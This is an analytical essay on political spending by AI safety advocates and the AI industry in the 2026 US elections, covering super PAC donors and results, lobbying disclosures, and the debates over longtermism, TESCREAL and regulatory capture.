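The evidence of ties to effective altruism is weaker for other donors. Jan Leike, who heads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave to both of Public First's party super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* calls him highly influential within effective altruism but cites no job, grant or statement to support this. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded an allied group called You Can Push Back and has no known tie to the movement.

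The largest gap in the record is who gave Public First Action the roughly $40 million it raised from donors other than Anthropic. Longtermists may have given most of it or very little.

Andreessen and Horowitz have no comparable tie on record. Brockman is harder to classify because Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI an early grant, but that is not a reason to call Leading the Future longtermist.

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) treats the two networks as one industry buying influence, and counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leading figures. This view is reasonable for Public First, since Anthropic would be subject to the rules it is paying to promote. A donation from Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of longtermist motives than one from someone with no stake in the industry.

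### Donations from employees

Staff at AI companies also gave directly to candidates. Each person can legally give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 if the candidate runs in both a primary and a general election. These gifts are small compared with a super PAC's budget, but a campaign can spend them as it likes, on organisers or rallies as well as advertising.

By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer. Donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, which implies that there were only about 70 of them. The most generous gave more than $146,000 across several campaigns. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000 in 162 donations, and many of their largest donors seemed to work on safety.

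The two biggest recipients of the Anthropic money were Alex Bores, who wrote the New York bill and received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill and received more than $110,000. Employees of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Redwood Research also gave to them. These donations are the clearest documented links between longtermist organisations and the 2026 elections, but they don't show that the candidates themselves hold longtermist beliefs.

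Anthropic started a conventional corporate political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April. It had raised $119,019 from employees by the time Transformer wrote about it, and had not yet chosen any candidates to support.

### The populist groups

Two other committees spent money against the industry's allies and are often grouped with Public First. Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026, is funded by employees of AI companies and by teachers' and professors' unions. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy created Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million of spending in October.

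In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) calls these groups AI populists and distinguishes them from the AI safety network. They worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself, and they want to make it embarrassing for politicians to take the industry's money. Some of the employees who fund Guardrails Alliance may be longtermists. But its case against the industry doesn't depend on concern about extinction, and neither group is known to have received a grant from a longtermist funder.

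### The New York primary

Weigel noted that Bores was running for an open House seat in Manhattan and was not close to being the frontrunner when Leading the Future began opposing him in November 2025. Think Big later spent about $8 million against him.

Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Together with other AI safety committees, it spent $19 million on his side (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, created one of those other committees. Micah Lasher, the favourite, had no large AI donor but had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher won by 39% to 35% on 23 June.

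Lasher told both AI companies that night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had also campaigned on AI safety, supports a moratorium on data centres, and later called for "aggressive federal regulation". In a post on Encode's website, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

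Nathan Calvin of Encode claims in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attack began, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The publicity surely helped, but the $19 million presumably did too. Encode had supported the RAISE Act and had reason to credit the backlash.

The race did more obvious damage to Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, another donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. The super PAC reported no new donations between July and September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

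The networks opposed each other in fewer races than their rivalry suggests. Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a fraud conviction, lost in Illinois in March after Think Big spent over $1 million supporting him and Jobs and Democracy spent about as much opposing him. But the Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reports that both networks opposed progressives who wanted heavier regulation.

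In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to protect Valerie Foushee from a progressive challenger. Foushee had signed the 2023 House letter that criticised the quality of AI safety research, so Public First evidently did not choose candidates simply by how alarmed they were about AI.

### What the two sides spent

By 6 November, the side that favours regulation, including the populist groups, had spent $44.4 million directly on federal candidates, and the industry's side had spent $27.9 million, according to Gage, who uses a tracker that Transformer compiles from election filings. CNBC's count, summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, showed a much smaller gap on 20 October, at about $39 million to $34 million. The two counts probably include different allied groups.

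The networks' overall budgets were larger. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Such totals can include spending that the federal counts leave out, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. They can also count the same money twice. By mid-October, Leading the Future's super PAC had paid out $52 million, but $47 million of that had gone to other committees, which then spent it on advertising.

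These totals appeared before the 3 December deadline for committees' post-election reports. Committees must by law disclose large advertising purchases within a day or two, so the new reports should add more information about late donors than about late spending.

By either count of direct spending, the advocates of regulation outspent the industry's network, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a few worried researchers facing unlimited corporate money. Neither side spent a large amount by the standards of 2026. By comparison, Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

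### Results in November

Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can introduce an unknown candidate. By July, CNBC reported, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and Public First's only loss was Bores. Most of these candidates would probably have won anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes Al Olszewski, who felt differently after losing a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points to an opponent who had received $877,000 in advertising.

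In the general election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the figures. Of Public First's 17 candidates, 10 won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it put so much of its money into safe seats. The table lists the main contested or closely watched races in which either network supported a candidate, in the primary or later.

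| Race | Candidate | Supported by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future | Won |
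| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Rhett Marques, Republican | Public First | Lost |
| Texas, 9th district | Alex Mealer, Republican | Public First | Lost |
| Texas, 35th district | Carlos De La Cruz, Republican | Public First | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First | Won |
| California, 11th district | Scott Wiener, Democrat | Public First | Won |
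| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Public First | Won |
| Ohio, 7th district | Brian Poindexter, Democrat | Public First | Won |
| Pennsylvania, 7th district | Bob Brooks, Democrat | Public First | Won |

The most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there supporting Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

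The candidates' parties alone were enough to predict 12 of the 13 results in the table, though Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats took 260 House seats and gained nine in the Senate, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat, who was backed by the anti-regulation network, beat the candidate backed by the pro-regulation network.

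A national swing this large obscures any effect of the AI money. Measuring that effect would require comparing the funded candidates with similar candidates in similar districts who received none, and the donors did not choose their districts at random. Without Public First's help, the Democrats it backed might still have won, and the Republicans it backed might have lost by more.

The populists' record has the same problem. Gage reports that they won 11 times out of 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so the total is ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, and the tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. A Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat, so it is the best single piece of evidence that the populists' spending made a difference. Guardrails Alliance had put $300,000 behind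 Gonzalez-Torres and spent more against Gomez, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. The issue had ranked only 29th out of 39 in David Shor's polling in June and 22nd in September.

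The questions differ, however, because voters can call any number of issues a major factor, but to rank issues they must weigh AI against the cost of living and everything else. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day.

In August, survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 Americans about data centres, and about 65% opposed having them in their own communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it. Opponents favoured the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%.

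Opposition to data centres was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. That opposition could reflect something else, such as anger at Trump, who had championed data centres. The survey is reasonable evidence that the issue helped Democrats a little, but it doesn't show that fear of catastrophe helped them.

### Jobs, children, data centres and catastrophe

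Much of the networks' own advertising did not mention AI. Koltai, writing for the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran advertisements about other issues, including one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies.

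This was deliberate, at least on the industry's side. Leading the Future had planned from the start to talk about subjects voters already cared about, as Fairshake had done. A win for either network is therefore very weak evidence of what voters think of its policies.

Candidates who did talk about AI mostly discussed its effects on daily life. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned on unease about data centres and defeated Republican incumbents. Andrews promised to protect children online and keep phones out of schools. Lasher spoke of "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

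A few candidates went further. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, described it as "the existential crisis of our time", and won. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, after his own victory, said that technology magnates were building bunkers while warning that their creations might cause human extinction. A longtermist could agree with that, but Ossoff was also attacking billionaires, which Democrats would do without longtermist influence.

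The winners also did not necessarily adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds become governor-elect of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI regulation. The super PAC also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and said it would return in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, so they would need at least four Republican votes. Public First had spent money on Republican candidates to build support in both parties, but most of them lost.

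## Three disputed claims about the lobbying

Critics of AI safety advocates make three complaints that aren't about any one law or election. They say the advocates' lobbying depends on a philosophy few voters share, distracts officials from harm AI is already doing, and mainly helps large AI companies. The critics use "lobbying" to mean any effort to shape policy. American law defines it more narrowly, which matters when comparing budgets.

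### Does the case for AI safety policy need longtermism?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it does not. Both have documented ties to longtermism. According to their working paper, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when they wrote the chapter for the Oxford volume.

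They use a method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. An agency estimates how much people would pay for a slightly lower chance of dying, then uses this to calculate the average value of saving one life. The Department of Transportation's lowest estimate is $7 million.

Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then goes as follows:

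1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Agencies count future benefits for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 7% a year for ten years, the value falls to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

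About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, and that alone would justify the package's cost. Under less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a low bar. By my arithmetic, the package would break even at about one in 1,600.

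The share of the risk that the package would need to remove depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Ord's estimates, which imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, so the package would need to remove about a twentieth of the risk. If the true risk were a tenth of that, the package would need to remove more than half of it, which is much harder to believe.

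AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. At the same value per life, that money would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one in 65,000. But the evidence is weakest for the AI part. For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley can point to Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. There has never been an AI catastrophe on which to base a similar estimate.

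People who expect AI to become dangerous soon can worry about it without any concern for distant generations. Road accidents kill about 41,000 Americans a year, which gives each person a risk of roughly 0.12% over a decade. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years believes they are about 40 times more likely to die from AI than in a road accident.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermism would be a poor guide for governments because it justifies too much. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept almost any sacrifice to make it slightly less likely. It might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable". They advise longtermists to ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit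 test, plus any extra protection voters are willing to pay for.

A distinctly longtermist policy, then, would require large sacrifices from people alive today and mainly help their distant descendants. Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and the state laws in California and New York contain nothing like this. They mostly require companies to test their models, plan for dangers and report what they find.

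A slowdown is a harder case, because it could also delay medical advances. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so each year of delay means six million more deaths. Someone who cares only about the eight billion people now alive should still accept a one-year delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. On the figures in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the same reduction would justify a delay of more than 750,000 years. Longtermists and others can therefore support the same short pause but disagree about a ban lasting generations.

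### The TESCREAL account

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, think the ideology matters much more than this. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, which all look forward to technology transforming humanity, and rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the term while Torres was putting together a series on eugenics for the site.

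In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists are still widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to work on systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, because people can develop safety procedures for such systems.

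Some of the history is accurate. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society, and Bostrom has been both a prominent transhumanist and a founder of longtermism. But an idea's origins do not settle whether a law based on it, such as a requirement to report dangerous incidents, is sensible.

Critics of the account mostly object to treating the seven movements as one. Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that the label lumps together people with very different beliefs. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared the account to a conspiracy theory. All three critics have some sympathy for the movements, but Brennan's objection is hard to dismiss because the label covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. The label is therefore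 not much help in predicting which AI bill someone will support.

DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became such a dominant goal in AI. The paper explains that more convincingly than it explains the lobbying. Gebru and Torres want companies to stop trying to build AGI at all, a much stronger demand than anything in SB 1047.

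### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of AI systems at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, have argued that the lobbying distracts officials from present harms. So has AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They worry that officials, who have limited time and staff, will study how a future model might escape control while people are already losing jobs, benefits or their freedom because of faulty software.

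Some critics think a focus on hypothetical threats suits AI companies. According to an opinion piece in The Wire Science, the companies' leaders give up far less by warning about such a threat than by dealing with harm their products are already causing. That was a fair suspicion in 2023, when executives could sign a statement about extinction without accepting any limits.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. They ran three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans beforehand. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them.

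The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Emma Hoes does not seem to have been looking for a result that would please safety advocates. In a post announcing the result, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, she called existential risk "sci-fi doom". Her co-author, Fabrizio Gilardi, said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate should not be "either-or".

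The experiments are good evidence against one version of the complaint, but Raji and the others are mainly worried about officials. Survey respondents can say they are very concerned about every danger listed, but a committee chair has limited time, and an afternoon hearing on rogue AI agents takes time that could have gone to discrimination in hiring. The participants also saw only a few headlines, whereas officials may hear from the same advisers for years.

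*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how those advisers came to agree with one another. It looks at four activities that hold the AI safety field together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn in by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have formed a community whose moral convictions and claims to knowledge reinforce each other. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to shape the debate.

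This describes a plausible way for longtermists to affect what officials pay attention to. But the study is about how the field grew, and it did not measure whether officials spent less time on other harms as a result. Measuring that would require comparing hearings, staff time or bills before and after the advisers arrived.

The available counts of legislation are much cruder. The American Action Forum lists at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classes about half as "mitigating harms", but that category is too broad to be useful here. State laws offer a better comparison. Of the 131 AI laws that an industry group counted in 2025, only a few were about catastrophe, including those in California and New York. Most dealt with matters such as fake pornography, chatbots and the government's own use of AI, so any attempt by advocates to crowd out such laws had very little success.

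AI safety groups have also helped with some laws unrelated to extinction. According to Legis1 (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. The safety groups that fought the 2025 moratorium were defending hundreds of state laws, most of which had nothing to do with extinction. Colorado did weaken its law against discriminatory algorithms in 2026, but the pressure came from industry and the Trump administration.

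The critics' best example is Britain, where the government dismissed its advisers on public-sector algorithms while recruiting experts on frontier models. Even there, nobody has shown that concern about catastrophe kept ministers from doing more about algorithms.

Advocates have a practical reason to address present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. The Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation may later have made catastrophe easier to imagine, but candidates in the 2026 elections still talked mostly about jobs, children and electricity bills.

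### Does regulation serve large AI companies?

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Established companies may support rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. They may also accept mild rules that change little but let them say the government oversees them.

Marc Andreessen made the accusation in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story about bans on alcohol. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they made money selling illegal drink. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free, open-source models.

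Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win. His example is the American banking reform of 2010, which he says was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left them bigger than before. He has an interest in the question too, since his firm invests in start-ups and he is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

By 2026 Anthropic had become the main target. David Sacks accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Space Daily. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, said a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors" (quoted in Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

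Supporters of the laws usually reply that the revenue thresholds in California and New York spare small companies, such as a start-up with a dozen employees, most of the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic have to meet. It is difficult to see how such laws protect big companies from small competitors.

The reply doesn't cover every case. A company that grows past the threshold takes on costs that its older rivals are used to paying, though at that size it can probably afford them. A start-up that depends on free models could also suffer if large developers stopped releasing them, a common objection to SB 1047. Licensing would have been a more serious barrier. OpenAI's Sam Altman and RAND's leaders supported some form of it in 2023, but neither Congress nor any state adopted it.

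Companies that expected to profit from these rules would probably not have put so much effort into opposing them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* reports that OpenAI and AI investors also resisted the Biden administration's proposed rule on reporting to the Commerce Department. The Trump administration formally withdrew the rule in December 2025. The article links the withdrawal to donations, including $5 million that another of Altman's companies gave to Trump's super PAC nine days before he revoked Biden's order. The donations are a weak explanation for the revocation, because Republicans had promised it in their platform the previous summer, but they don't suggest that the industry wanted regulation.

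The companies' public position has since changed. After Altman called for caution in September 2026, Alex Bores complained that OpenAI's lobbyists now claimed "to have supported all the bills they lobbied against", according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*.

Anthropic is the most plausible "bootlegger", a company that backs regulation because it stands to profit, since it supported SB 53 and funds Public First. But it spent a month in 2024 weakening SB 1047, and SB 53 required little that the leading companies had not already promised. This looks more like mild regulatory capture, in which a company gets a rule it can accept, than an attempt to shut out competitors. Many safety advocates wanted stricter rules.

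Anthropic has more to gain from limits on chip exports, because they slow down Chinese developers, whose free models compete with Claude. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, as did Nvidia, which loses sales because of them. Anthropic's leaders may believe that the controls make the world safer, but they would have a commercial reason to support them even if they didn't.

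An agreement to slow down could raise the same suspicion. OpenAI lobbied that quarter for antitrust protection so that AI companies could share information. Companies may need that protection to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. But if a few leading companies agreed on how fast to improve their products, they could also spend less on competing. Whether this amounted to capture would depend largely on who set the limits and whether outsiders could check them.

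Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says the companies' lobbying has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). That support could include help with data centres and government contracts. If she is right, people who look for capture only in safety laws are missing much of it.

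### What each side spends on lobbying

American companies and nonprofits must report every quarter what they spend on federal lobbying. The table gives the figures for five companies in millions of dollars. The 2025 totals come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, Raw Story and *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*. The 2026 figures come from Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026), Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

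| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | Nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | Less than 5.9 |
| Nvidia | Almost 5 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | Just under 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Meta spent about $19 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Much of Meta's and Google's lobbying is about subjects other than AI, such as competition and children's use of social media. But the AI companies are catching up. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

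The Project On Government Oversight (POGO)'s *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 22% from the second quarter and nearly 60% from a year earlier. The three companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two used the lobbying law's definition. Different definitions make the companies harder to compare, but they cannot change the sum of the same three figures. POGO may have counted reports from outside firms hired by the companies as well as the companies' own.

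Safety groups seem to spend much less. Legis1 puts ARI's lobbying at $2.81 million. Even if ARI spent all of that in one year, the total would be slightly less than OpenAI's 2025 spending and about a ninth of Meta's. Issue One found that six large technology companies, including the five in the table, paid for 324 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

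Brendan Steinhauser, whose group supported the AI Kill Switch Act, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is an exaggeration. Anthropic supports some regulation and was the second-biggest spender of the three AI companies that quarter. Earle reports that it has also given $40 million to Public First Action.

Federal reports also omit much of the advocates' work because they do not cover lobbying in the states, where safety groups have been most active. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists within days of each other in early January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors.

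Grants to think tanks are a much bigger omission. On the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), the standard disclosure form, filers estimate their lobbying income or expenses to the nearest $10,000. A foundation's gift to a research centre does not normally count, even if the centre's staff later advise the White House. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and RAND would therefore not appear, nor would the salaries of Horizon's fellows.

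Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety and security and to building up the field in 2025, nearly five times the $71 million that eight large technology companies spent on federal lobbying that year. Most people would not call the bulk of that money lobbying, because much of it paid for technical research and training. But a comparison of disclosed lobbying budgets alone leaves out the main way longtermist funders have paid for influence in Washington.

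Companies can also give money to think tanks, and these gifts do not normally count as lobbying. Google and Amazon, for example, have given to the R Street Institute, where the idea for the 2025 moratorium began.
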